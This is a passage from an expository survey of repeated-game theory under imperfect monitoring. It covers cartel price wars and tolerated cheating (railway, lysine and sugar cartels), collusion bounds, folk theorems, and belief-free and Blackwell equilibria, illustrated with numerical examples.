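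Other explanations do not rely on a trigger. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that in winter the approaching reopening of the lakes helped to explain cuts in the official rate, as did new competitors and unexpected changes in demand. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) attributes the breakdowns to the railways' heavy debts. It compares the railways with a cartel of express delivery companies, all of them creditors, that had no breakdowns in the same period. A comparison of two cartels cannot isolate the effect of debt, but it shows that the railways differed from the firms in the model in more than their monitoring.

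Ellison also tested the theory of Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, in which collusion becomes harder during booms, and found more support for Green and Porter. The railway studies give good evidence that the cartel alternated between high and low rates, but they do not show whether its price wars were an effective deterrent.

### Cartel members who cheat and go unpunished

Real cartel members often cheat, which firms in the Green–Porter equilibrium never do. *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* (Bernheim and Madsen, 2014) cites a survey of 22 European Commission decisions on cartels from 2000 to 2005. The survey classified nine of the cartels as discordant, meaning they had frequent bargaining problems and deviations throughout. Only six ran smoothly. The true share of discordant cartels is probably higher, since authorities are more likely to investigate cartels that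 work well.

The other members often knew about the cheating and did little. Producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, spent much of 1993 and 1994 discussing why European prices were below their target, and eventually blamed particular members for undercutting. They briefly suspended sales to push the price back up, but Bernheim and Madsen found no sign that they punished those members. The president of Archer Daniels Midland, one of the producers, told executives of a Japanese rival that "our competitors are our friends and our customers are our enemies", which fits this leniency.

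At meetings from 1991 to 1996, makers of nucleotides, which enhance the flavour of food, complained about undercutting. Each time, they set a new price and urged one another to respect it. A citric acid cartel held special meetings about one member it suspected of undercutting, but apparently didn't change its agreement in response. In the 1920s, members of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar producers, gave secret discounts and kickbacks. When the others discovered a trick, the member responsible would apologize and stop, the cartel would ban the practice, and members would invent a new trick.

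Imperfect monitoring can account for some unintended price cuts. For example, salespeople who don't know about the cartel might offer discounts against their employer's wishes. Other firms could not tell these discounts from deliberate cheating, so they would sometimes have to punish both. But imperfect monitoring does not explain why cartels leave deliberate cheating unpunished.

Bernheim and Madsen attribute tolerated cheating to limited patience rather than poor information. In their model, each of two firms can serve its home market more cheaply than its rival can. Bidding for any customer has a fixed cost, and the firms bid without seeing each other's offers. They are patient enough to sustain some collusion but not to divide the market at the monopoly price.

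For example, suppose each market has one customer, who will pay at most 12. Serving the home customer costs a firm 1, serving the rival's customer costs 3, and each bid costs another 1. At the monopoly price of 12, a firm earns 10 at home. If it also slightly undercut its rival, it would earn almost 18 in total, but punishment would then reduce the value of its later profits to zero. If δ is 0.4, keeping to the agreement is worth 10/(1 − 0.4), or 16.7, so the firm would cheat. At a price of 8, it earns 6 at home and could take almost 4 more from the rival. Keeping to the agreement is then worth 10 and cheating almost 10, so the threat of punishment is just enough to deter cheating.

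The firms still cannot simply charge 8 and leave each other's customers alone. A firm that was sure its rival would stay away would raise its home price to 12. The others' threat of punishment could not prevent this, because a firm that expected to be punished anyway could also undercut its rival. It would then earn 10 at home and almost 4 away, more than the 10 that keeping to the agreement is worth.

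Occasional raids solve this problem. In equilibrium, the rival sometimes bids between 8 and 12 for the home firm's customer, so the home firm risks losing the sale if it charges more than 8. With these numbers, the home firm charges 8 in 80% of periods, 12 in 11%, and a price in between in the rest. The rival bids in 36% of periods and wins the customer in about 6%, just often enough to cover its costs. The firms start a price war only after a raid at or below the floor price of 8, so these raids go unpunished. Each firm earns as much as it would if both charged 8 and stayed at home, but customers pay more on average.

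In Bernheim and Madsen's model, price-cutting and a lack of retaliation are both part of how an effective cartel operates, though they say defence lawyers often cite them as proof that a cartel did not work. The model also predicts that retaliation is less likely when a firm takes another's customer at a higher price. Bernheim and Madsen did not test this prediction, and it would be hard to test with records of real cartels because the floor price may be unclear. The model also does not fully explain their examples. Firms in the model respond only to how low the price was, but the Sugar Institute apparently tolerated cheating as long as a member stopped once the others had found out.

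## How much cooperation a noisy public signal can support

In Green and Porter's model, firms respond to a low price with a price war of a set length. Later theorists asked how much cooperation a noisy public signal could support if players could choose any punishment. When the signal is either good or bad and every punishment falls on the whole group, a short formula gives the answer.

### The best payoff under collective punishment

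Suppose two towns on a lake have agreed not to dump waste, with payoffs on the same scale as the bakers'. The bad signal is a high pollution reading, which has probability p if neither town dumps and q if one does.

Let v be a town's average payoff per round, and let F be the loss it expects after a high reading, valued in the round of that reading. F works like a fine, except that the loss comes from a period of mutual dumping instead of a payment.

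A town that holds back earns 1 per round and expects to lose F with probability p, so

v = 1 − pF.

Dumping gains the town g but raises the probability of the fine from p to q. The town therefore holds back if

g ≤ (q − p)F.

A larger fine than necessary only makes false alarms more expensive, so the best fine is F = g/(q − p). Substituting this into the first equation gives

v = 1 − pg/(q − p) = 1 − g/(L − 1),

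where L is the likelihood ratio, q/p.

The future also has to be valuable enough for the towns to lose that much. The heaviest fine available is permanent mutual dumping, which costs a town δv/(1 − δ). For this to be at least g/(q − p), the discount factor has to satisfy

δ ≥ g/[q − p + (1 − p)g].

With perfect monitoring, p is 0 and q is 1, so this becomes the standard g/(1 + g). The table shows results for g = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

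| Detection rate q | Likelihood ratio L | Fine needed F | Best average payoff v | Lowest δ that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 10 | 0 | none |

The discount factor does not appear in the formula for v. If q is 0.30, the towns need a δ of at least 0.77 to impose the fine, but further patience doesn't raise their payoff above 0.75. More patient towns use a milder version of the punishment. At δ = 0.9, each town would lose 6.75 from permanent dumping, so they need to suspend the agreement for only four or five rounds to impose the fine of 2.5. Alternatively, they could hold a public lottery after each high reading and abandon the agreement for good with probability 0.37.

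Restraint requires L to be greater than 1 + g. At L = 1.5, false alarms wipe out everything the towns gain from the agreement, however patient they are. For towns with a given discount factor, cooperation collapses abruptly, before L falls that far. At δ = 0.8, a detection rate of 0.275 supports an average payoff of 0.71. If detection gets any worse, even permanent dumping is too weak a punishment, and the best payoff drops to 0. An observer who saw the towns cooperating fairly well at a detection rate of 0.30 would have no warning that a fall to 0.27 would end the agreement.

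Signals with the same L support the same payoff, though they may require different amounts of patience. The jumpy alarm described earlier, with p = 0.45 and q = 0.90, supports a payoff of 0.5, as does the signal in the third row of the table, but it requires a δ of only 0.69 instead of 0.91.

### Future play as a reward or a fine

The main idea of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990) is to treat the rest of the game as an additional payoff that depends on today's signal. This turns an endless game into a one-period problem. In each period, players receive today's payoff and a promised value for the rest of the game, which can differ from one signal to another. The promise is credible only if some equilibrium of the remaining game delivers that value.

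Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti call a set of payoffs self-generating if players can achieve each payoff in it with some action today and promised future payoffs drawn only from the same set, without any player gaining by deviating. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff. With q = 0.30 and δ = 0.9, the towns' payoffs of 0.75 and 0 form a self-generating set. The towns achieve 0.75 by holding back today, then continuing to do so after a low reading and running the lottery after a high one. They achieve 0 by dumping today and expecting 0 in future.

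The same reasoning gives a method for computing all equilibrium payoffs. One starts with every feasible payoff, removes those that players cannot achieve with promises of future payoffs from the current set, and repeats this with what is left. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also proved that the set of average equilibrium payoffs does not shrink as players become more patient.

Their other main result is that efficient schemes need only extreme promises. To see why, suppose the towns can read the exact pollution level, which follows a bell curve, and that dumping by one town raises the average level by one standard deviation. The towns can now choose how high the level must be before they punish. With g = 0.5, the choices include the following.

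| Punish when the level exceeds its normal average by | False-alarm rate p | Detection rate q | Fine needed F | Average payoff v | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 15.9% | 3.7 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 2.3% | 23.4 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Very high readings are much better evidence of dumping than moderately high ones, so a rare, severe punishment wastes less than a frequent, mild one. The towns should therefore set the alarm level as high as the harshest available punishment allows. After each reading, they either continue with the best equilibrium or switch to the worst one.

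The same three economists had applied this reasoning to cartels like Green and Porter's in a 1986 paper. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005) quotes Pearce's later account of the result, in which the firms only ever produce two quantities. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) write in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that the firms in this scheme overproduce heavily during a price war, because low prices make a return to collusion more likely. The war therefore has no set length, unlike the one in Green and Porter's model.

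Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that making a public signal more informative never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs. One signal is more informative than another in this sense if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. The set cannot shrink because players with the better signal could add the noise themselves, using a public lottery, and then play as before. The result compares signals that arrive at the same time, which matters when reports come late.

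### A partnership that patience cannot make efficient

If the public signal is normally distributed, sufficiently patient players can get as close to full cooperation as they like, because the likelihood ratio of extreme readings has no upper limit. They cannot do this when the signal has only two values, and Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) showed how much patient players can lose as a result in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*.

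Two partners run a business that either succeeds, which pays each of them 1, or fails, which pays them nothing. Neither can see how hard the other works. The probability of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1, and effort *a* costs a partner *ka*². The table gives the results for *k* = 2.8.

| | Effort of each partner | Probability of success | Average payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
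| One-shot equilibrium | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Efficient effort | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |
| Best equilibrium of the repeated game | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |

The formula for v shows why the partners cannot sustain the efficient effort. If one partner cuts effort from 0.36 to 0.18, the probability of failure rises from 29% to 46%, so L is about 1.6. The shirker's gain g is exactly 1 on the scale where efficient effort is worth 1 and the one-shot equilibrium 0, so restraint would require an L above 2.

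In the best equilibrium, the partners avoid false alarms by working too hard. When each puts in effort of 0.5, the business always succeeds, so a failure would prove that someone had shirked. The partners threaten to return to the one-shot equilibrium after the first failure, but never have to. The extra work uses up almost two thirds of what they could have gained from cooperating. If k is 3 or more, overwork is so burdensome that no equilibrium gives the pair a higher average payoff than the one-shot equilibrium.

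Radner and his co-authors proved that this ceiling is the same for every discount factor below 1, so even extremely patient partners cannot achieve full efficiency. They could achieve it if they did not discount the future at all.

Radner and colleagues compare the partnership with an employment relationship in which only the worker's conduct is hidden. The worker needs a reward after good results as well as a punishment after bad ones, and the employer can pay the reward out of their own profit. Two partners whose efforts are both hidden would need rewards at the same time. If they already earn as much as they can together, nothing is left to pay for those rewards, so they must accept less than the efficient payoff.

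### Signals that tell deviators apart

The two towns lose value because they punish each other at the same time. If one town's loss could be the other's gain, a false alarm would transfer value without destroying it. This works only if the reading helps show who dumped.

Suppose the lake has a sensor near each town. When both towns hold back, the sensors point to the first town with a 5% chance, to the second with a 5% chance, and otherwise show nothing unusual. A town that dumps raises the chance that they point to it from 5% to 25%, without changing the chance that they point to the other. If the towns ignore which town the sensors point to and treat the signal as a collective alarm, it has p = 0.10 and q = 0.30, so it supports a payoff of 0.75.

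Now suppose the town that the sensors point to pays 2.5 to the other. Dumping raises a town's expected payment by 20% of 2.5, or 0.5, which cancels the gain. If both towns hold back, each pays as often as it receives, so false alarms cost them nothing on average and both earn 1.

Payments between the towns can't deter both from dumping when the signal shows only that someone has dumped. If the first town pays the second after every high reading, the first has a reason to hold back, but the second has an added reason to dump. Dividing the payments differently doesn't help, because dumping by either town raises the chance of a payment equally, and whatever one town pays, the other receives. The deterrents therefore add up to zero, so the payments give at least one town no reason to hold back. The towns can deter each other only by reducing their combined payoff after high readings.

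Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, turned this observation into a general theorem. Their central condition is that deviations by different players lead to different signal probabilities. Under this and some technical conditions, the folk theorem holds as it does under perfect monitoring.

Players can reward and punish each other without money by aiming for an average payoff slightly below the maximum, which leaves room to improve one player's future payoffs while lowering another's. More patient players can spread each reward or punishment over a longer time, so each adjustment is smaller and the group gives up less of the maximum payoff.

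*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) states a version of the condition, called pairwise full rank, in terms of a matrix. Each row gives the probability of each signal when one of the two players takes a particular action. The rank, or number of independent rows, must be one less than the total number of the players' actions. With two actions each, the rank must be three, which requires at least three possible signals. The sensors have three, but the partnership has only two, success and failure, so it can't meet the condition. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the 1994 proof of one of the supporting results. The result was still correct, and the authors published a new proof in an *Erratum*.

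Sales figures are one signal that helps tell cartel members apart. In *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004) studied firms that hide their prices but can see one another's sales. They found that punishing all firms alike cannot sustain any collusion. Suppose two firms start a price war whenever their shares are very unequal. A firm that cuts its price slightly is more likely to get an unusually large share but less likely to get an unusually small one. The risk of a war hardly changes, so it does not deter the cut. Punishing only the firm with the large share avoids this problem.

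### News, delays and quick reactions

Under perfect monitoring, a lower interest rate, more frequent chances to change actions, and faster reports all help cooperation in the same way. Each makes the future more important relative to what a defector can gain before the others respond. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that when monitoring is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes can make cooperation harder.

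The effect of quicker reactions depends on whether news is bad or good. Suppose two partners run a workshop where the weekly probability of an accident is 1% if both are careful and 3% if one is careless. If they review their agreement every day instead of every week, both probabilities fall to about a seventh, but their ratio, L, remains 3. The partners therefore do about equally well by punishing each other after accidents whether they review daily or weekly.

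Now suppose the partners run a laboratory, and the signal is whether they make a discovery. The probability of a discovery each week is 10% if both work and 5% if one shirks. The only bad signal is a week without a discovery, which happens 90% of the time if both work and 95% if one shirks. L is only 1.06, too low to sustain cooperation if g is 0.5. If the partners had to fix their effort for 50 weeks at a time, the probability of no discovery in that period would be 0.5% if both worked and 7.7% if one shirked. L would then be about 15, which would support a payoff of 0.96.

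Sannikov and Skrzypacz found a similar problem in markets where information arrives as a continuous stream of noisy prices. In their model, two firms choose output as in Green and Porter's model. As the time between output decisions shrinks to zero, the most the firms can earn falls to what they would earn by competing.

The table applies their argument to two firms in a prisoner's dilemma with g = 0.5. Over 64 days, cheating by one firm moves the average price by one standard deviation of the noise, and the discount factor is 0.9. For each interval between decisions, the firms choose the best trigger price.

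| Days between decisions | Discount factor per decision | Effect of cheating on the average price, in standard deviations | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.19 | 4 | 0 |
| 256 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.974 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.125 | 0 |

When firms make decisions every 1,024 days, a cheat earns so much before the next decision that the prospect of losing future profits cannot deter it. When they decide daily, a cheat gains little, but the price is such a poor indicator of cheating that the firms would have to start price wars far too often. The best interval is somewhere in between. Sannikov and Skrzypacz found the same pattern in their model.

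Firms that decide every day receive the same prices as those that decide every 64 days, but they can't simply judge each other on the 64-day average, because each will react to the daily prices. If prices are high early in the 64 days, a price war at the end is unlikely, and each firm can overproduce fairly safely. If prices are low, each would like the other to cut output to prevent the war. Each firm foresees this and overproduces from the start, expecting its rival to share the cost of cutting output later. Side payments don't solve the problem either, because the price still depends only on total output.

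Withholding the daily figures would solve it, which is why late reports can help. Suppose the towns receive their readings two rounds at a time and punish only if both are high. With restraint, this has probability p². Dumping in one round raises it to pq, so the expected loss from false alarms is again g/(L − 1), but now once every two rounds. If they wait for T rounds and punish only if every reading is high, their average payoff is approximately

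v = 1 − g/[T(L − 1)].

With g = 0.5 and L = 3, the payoff rises from 0.75 to about 0.88 with reports every two rounds and 0.95 with reports every five. Delay can also sustain an agreement that would fail with immediate reports. With L = 1.5, the payoff rises from 0 to about 0.5 when the towns wait for two rounds.

Delayed reports require a far more severe punishment, because a false alarm becomes so rare. In the example with L = 3 and p = 0.10, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.77 to about 0.97 with two-round reports and to about 0.99996 with five-round reports. Someone also has to hide the early readings from the towns. If they saw a low reading in the first round, they would know that they could not be punished at the end of the second, so both would dump.

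This does not contradict Kandori's result, because a delayed report is not just a noisy version of an immediate one. The delay also changes what players know when they choose their actions.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz point to the lysine cartel, whose members could not tell from the market price which of them was overproducing. The members then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month. A company that sold more than its allotment would have to buy lysine from those that had sold less. This identified the overproducer, made its penalty benefit the others, and replaced the continuous stream of prices with a monthly total. These changes fit the theory well, but one cartel's experience is not enough to tell which of the three it needed.

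In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study agreements in which punishment depends on accumulated evidence. Players agree to randomize between actions with specified probabilities, and they see one another's actions but not the probabilities used. They cooperate until a statistical test finds sufficient evidence that someone is departing from the agreed probabilities, and then punish permanently. Anti-doping authorities similarly compare an athlete's blood values over time with natural variation.

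One version of the test limits the probability of ever punishing an innocent player, even over an infinite game, but it guarantees detection only of players who deviate in the same way in every round, not those who cheat now and then. The other version examines separate blocks of rounds and deters any deviation, but it does not limit the overall risk of a false punishment. Capitaine and colleagues also relax the usual definition of equilibrium so that players can disregard very unlikely histories. Their players see actual actions, which is much better information than a cartel gets from a market price.

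### A limit that applies to every scheme

The folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin takes a signal as given and makes players as patient as necessary. It does not say how much patience a particular signal requires. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit that covers both at once. In any equilibrium,

gain from defecting ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

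Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For each signal, one takes the difference between its probability with and without the deviation, squares it, and divides by its probability without the deviation. The sum over all signals is the detectability, which statisticians call the χ²-divergence. For a signal that is either good or bad, it equals

(q − p)²/[p(1 − p)].

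With p = 0.10, detectability is 1.78 at q = 0.50, 0.44 at q = 0.30 and 0.11 at q = 0.20. Halving the difference between q and p cuts detectability to a quarter, so δ/(1 − δ) must be four times as high to compensate. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 would have to rise to about 0.973.

Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies over the course of the game. As with Green and Porter's price wars, some of this variation is unavoidable even if nobody deviates, because it gives players the incentive to cooperate.

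The proof starts from the fact that a deviation can reduce a player's expected future payoff only if signals respond to actions and future payoffs respond to signals. A standard inequality limits this loss to the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of those future payoffs. Players need such an incentive in every period, but the variance comes from payoffs that they receive later. Adding up these requirements over the whole game gives the bound. Earlier bounds were derived one history at a time and allowed incentives to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). Sugaya and Wolitzky show that incentives can grow on average only in proportion to the square root of 1/(1 − δ), because a strong incentive at one moment leaves less payoff variation for incentives at other moments.

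A prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1 illustrates the bound. Each player's action produces its own public signal, which is correct with probability π. The table gives the upper limit on the players' average payoff.

| Accuracy of the signal π | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| 0.51 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.875 |

Where the limit is 0.5, the bound rules out any mutual restraint. Players would average 0.5 by taking turns exploiting each other, but the bound does not show that they can sustain even that. In the other cells, too, the best equilibrium payoff may be below the limit.

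The bound holds whether players see the same signals or different ones. Players cannot get around it by changing how they share information, because it would hold even if a neutral mediator collected all the signals and privately advised each player what to do.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse for public signals that provide separate, independent evidence about each player. If detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ, and no signal is extremely rare, players can achieve almost any payoffs that improve on the one-shot equilibrium. Neither result applies when detectability is between the level that rules out cooperation and the level that guarantees it.

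The converse also helps explain why collusion fails when firms react quickly to a market price. Shorter periods reduce detectability and 1 − δ in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. With a separate signal for each player, sufficiently patient players can cooperate however often they act. Collusion fails in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model because the price depends only on total output, so firms cannot tell from it which of them has cheated.

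## When each player sees a different signal

The salt producers and the lakeside towns always know whether a punishment phase has begun, but the farmer and the carpenter, like Stigler's sellers, cannot always tell. In *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, Sekiguchi (2000) argues that any economic model involves at least a little private monitoring, because people sometimes misread one another's actions without anyone else knowing.

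### Why a bad signal gets no response

Suppose the farmer and the carpenter trade once a week. They have the bakers' payoffs, with g and ℓ both at 0.5, and a weekly discount factor of 0.9. Each judges the other's work correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both plan to follow Grim, so each will work honestly until seeing a bad signal and then cheat for good.

In the first week, both work honestly. The table shows how likely each pair of signals is.

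| | Carpenter sees a good signal | Carpenter sees a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer sees a good signal | 81% | 9% |
| Farmer sees a bad signal | 9% | 1% |

Suppose the farmer sees a bad signal. He knows that the carpenter planned to work honestly, so he assumes the signal was a mistake. The bottom row shows a 90% chance that the carpenter saw a good signal, in which case he will go on working honestly. The farmer can expect a total of about 1.5 from then on if he carries out his threat and starts cheating, but about 3.6 if he acts as though the signal had been good, so he ignores it.

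The carpenter can work this out too. If the farmer will ignore a bad signal in the first week, the carpenter can cheat that week and gain 0.5 without being punished. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) calls this "a license to defect" and notes that more precise monitoring does not remove it. With an error rate of 1%, the farmer would be even more confident that the carpenter had seen a good signal.

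Changing the traders' patience doesn't help either. The top row of the table gives the same 90% as the bottom row, because the farmer can't infer anything from his own signal about what the carpenter saw. Unless he is exactly indifferent, he will act the same after a bad signal as after a good one, so the carpenter's conduct has no consequences. Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version of this in 1991. Sekiguchi explains that when private signals are independent, an equilibrium without randomization generally must repeat the one-shot equilibrium in every period, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that everyone always defects.

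### Starting with some chance of cheating

The farmer ignored the bad signal because he was certain that the carpenter had worked honestly. If the carpenter sometimes cheats from the start, a bad signal becomes evidence that he is cheating. Sekiguchi (1997) used this idea in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* to construct the first equilibrium with private monitoring that comes close to full cooperation. Each player begins by choosing at random between Grim and permanent defection, with odds that leave the other player indifferent between the two.

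*Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) extended the result to every prisoner's dilemma and gave formulas for how players' beliefs change. If the traders' discount factor is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the right probabilities are 74% for Grim and 26% for permanent cheating. The table follows a farmer who chose Grim.

| What the farmer has seen | Chance that the carpenter will work honestly next |
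|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 74% |
| A good signal in the first week | 87% |
| A bad signal in the first week | 22% |
| A bad signal after a long run of good ones | 42% |

The farmer prefers to work honestly when this chance is above 74% and to cheat when it is below. He therefore keeps working honestly after good signals and punishes after a bad one, which makes the threat credible. Even a long run of good signals never makes him more than 89% sure that the carpenter is still working honestly, because the carpenter may have just had a false alarm and started cheating.

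This credibility lowers the traders' payoffs, because they sometimes cheat from the first week and any false alarm ends their cooperation for good. Their average payoff is 0.59, whereas they could earn 1 with perfect monitoring and the same discount factor. They would do better with a slightly lower discount factor, because each would then have to start out honest more often to keep the other indifferent. The next table shows the highest average payoff that the traders can approach with this type of strategy.

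| Error rate | Chance of starting honestly | Discount factor | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 73% | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The threat can also fail if the traders are too patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, the farmer would prefer to work honestly whenever he was at least 19% sure the carpenter was still working honestly. After a long run of good signals, a single bad one would still leave him 42% sure, so he would overlook it instead of carrying out the threat.

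Glenn Ellison got around this by dividing one relationship into several. If the traders deal every day, they can let what happens on a Monday affect only later Mondays, and do the same for the other days. A daily discount factor of 0.9 then becomes 0.48 from one Monday to the next. Alternatively, they can hold a public lottery after each round and, on some outcomes, disregard everything that happened before.

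Bhaskar and Obara also extended the result to larger groups, under a further condition on the signals. Each member needs to consider only whether anyone has begun to defect. If signals are accurate, one player's defection soon leads all the others to defect.

Bhaskar showed in a separate paper that people don't have to decide whether to cheat by tossing a coin, a behavior that may seem implausible. Suppose the carpenter's costs vary a little and only he knows them. He can work honestly at the start if his costs are low and cheat if they are high. This looks random to the farmer, but the carpenter strictly prefers his choice in each case.

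A more serious limitation is that full cooperation is possible only if monitoring is almost perfect. Sekiguchi's result requires patient players, as the usual folk theorems do, but it also requires more accurate signals.

### Making beliefs irrelevant

Michele Piccione took a different approach, as did Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki. In their equilibria, each player's strategy keeps the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every possible history, so neither needs to guess what the other has seen. Economists call these equilibria belief-free.

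The farmer and the carpenter can do this with a simple rule, again with a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.9. Each begins by working honestly. After a bad signal, he starts cheating with a probability of about 8% and otherwise keeps working honestly. While cheating, he returns to honest work with a probability of about 8% after each good signal.

If the farmer is honest, the carpenter can gain 0.5 by cheating. Cheating raises the chance of a bad signal from 10% to 90%, and so raises the chance that the farmer starts cheating by 6.3 percentage points. The carpenter would lose about 7.9 from that switch, so his expected loss is 0.5, equal to his gain. If the farmer is cheating, the carpenter loses 0.5 by working honestly but gains as much from the higher chance that the farmer returns to honest work. In both cases the carpenter is indifferent between cheating and working honestly,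 and so is the farmer.

The traders' average payoff is 0.94, which equals 1 − g/(L − 1) with L = 9. This is the same formula as for collective punishment on a public signal. In both cases, a false alarm lowers the punished player's payoff without raising the other player's.

Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that patient players with sufficiently accurate signals can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimum in this way, even if the signals are independent. Takuo Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* proves a more general theorem, which covers any number of players and does not require accurate signals, communication or a public lottery. The players must be patient enough, and each must have enough possible signals. The theorem also holds only generically, so it may fail for exceptional combinations of signal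 probabilities.

### Equilibria that depend on exact indifference

Private monitoring therefore doesn't rule out cooperation in principle. But players in a belief-free equilibrium never strictly prefer to cooperate or to punish, and theorists have asked whether people would keep to such an equilibrium.

Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, considers a large population whose members meet in pairs and play the repeated game. Suppose everyone follows the 8% rule and earns 0.94, and then a few newcomers arrive who always cheat. The newcomers also earn 0.94 against established traders, because the rule gives a partner the same payoff for cheating as for cooperating. When two newcomers meet, each earns 0, but an established trader who meets a newcomer keeps trying to cooperate and earns −0.31. The newcomers therefore do better overall, and their strategy spreads.

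Heller proved that in the prisoner's dilemma and many public-goods games, every belief-free equilibrium fails a very mild test of stability, except those that only repeat a one-shot equilibrium. Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria fail it too. He leaves open whether some other strategy could sustain stable cooperation when signals are independent and players cannot communicate. He also cites an experiment in which subjects retaliated more severely when monitoring was more accurate, the opposite of what belief-free strategies require. With 20% errors, for example, the traders would have to respond to a bad signal 14% of the time instead of 8%.

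Cavounidis and his co-authors tested equilibria in another way. They define a Blackwell equilibrium, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, as a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. Players then need to know only that they are all patient enough, not exactly how patient. This is a reasonable requirement for an agreement between firms or countries, because interest rates change and the people within each organisation may differ in patience.

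Many of the arrangements in earlier sections pass this test. Grim works for the bakers at every discount factor above one third. If the towns suspend their agreement for a fixed number of rounds after each high reading, greater patience only strengthens the threat.

Randomized strategies usually fail it. The traders' initial odds of 74% to 26% were right only for a discount factor of exactly 0.5. If a carpenter uses those odds, a farmer with a discount factor of 0.49 would certainly cheat, and one with 0.51 would certainly work honestly. The 8% rule fails in the same way if the discount factor is not exactly 0.9.

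Cavounidis and colleagues show that no choice of odds can solve this. If a player is indifferent between two actions at every discount factor in some range, the two actions must lead to the same payoff in every round, including the current one. This is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round.

Under this test, permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma when private signals are independent and every signal can occur after every action. Consider the first round in which players randomize or let their conduct depend on what they have seen. Before that round, their conduct is fixed in advance, so one player's signals reveal nothing about the other's. A player could vary his conduct only if he were indifferent, and the test rules that out. Signals therefore never affect what anyone does, so both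 players defect in every round.

The result does not extend to all games. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose to be aggressive or mild. Each earns 4 if both are mild and 0 if both are aggressive. If they choose differently, the aggressive player earns 5 and the mild one 1. In one equilibrium of the one-shot game, both choose at random with equal odds. If each player's signal is wrong 10% of the time, they can be mild in odd rounds and use their signals in even rounds to decide whether to be aggressive. When both were mild in the odd round, this produces the equal odds of the one-shot equilibrium, so in the even round they are indifferent between the two moves at any discount factor. An aggressive move in an odd round makes the other player much more likely to be aggressive in the next, which is enough to deter it if the discount factor is 0.8 or more.

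The theorem also requires signals to be exactly independent, which the paper acknowledges is a special case. The paper leaves open whether small private variations in payoffs, like the carpenter's costs, could replace the randomization that its test rules out. The result is best read as a warning about finely tuned strategies, not as proof that two traders with imperfect information about each other are bound to cheat.

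### Signals that nearly agree

The farmer could infer almost nothing from his bad signal about what the carpenter had seen. This difficulty largely disappears when players' signals are strongly correlated.

Suppose the two towns learn the pollution reading over a bad telephone line. The true reading is high 10% of the time when neither dumps waste, and each town mishears it 1% of the time. A town that hears "high" can be 91% sure that the other heard the same, so it can start a punishment phase and expect the other to do so too. The farmer, by contrast, could be only 10% sure that the carpenter had also seen a bad signal.

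According to Heller's summary, George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed that an equilibrium with a public signal survives when signals are almost public, provided that players respond only to a limited number of recent signals. If the towns instead abandon their agreement for good after one high reading, a single misheard report can leave them permanently disagreeing about whether it still holds. If they respond only to recent readings, they soon agree again.

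Much weaker correlation can sometimes be enough. Bhaskar and Obara found that players can use Grim without randomization if their errors tend to occur together. With a 10% error rate, both players would err in the same round 1% of the time if their errors were independent. If they both err in more than about 1.1% of rounds, Grim is an equilibrium for some discount factors, though the range is narrow just above that threshold.

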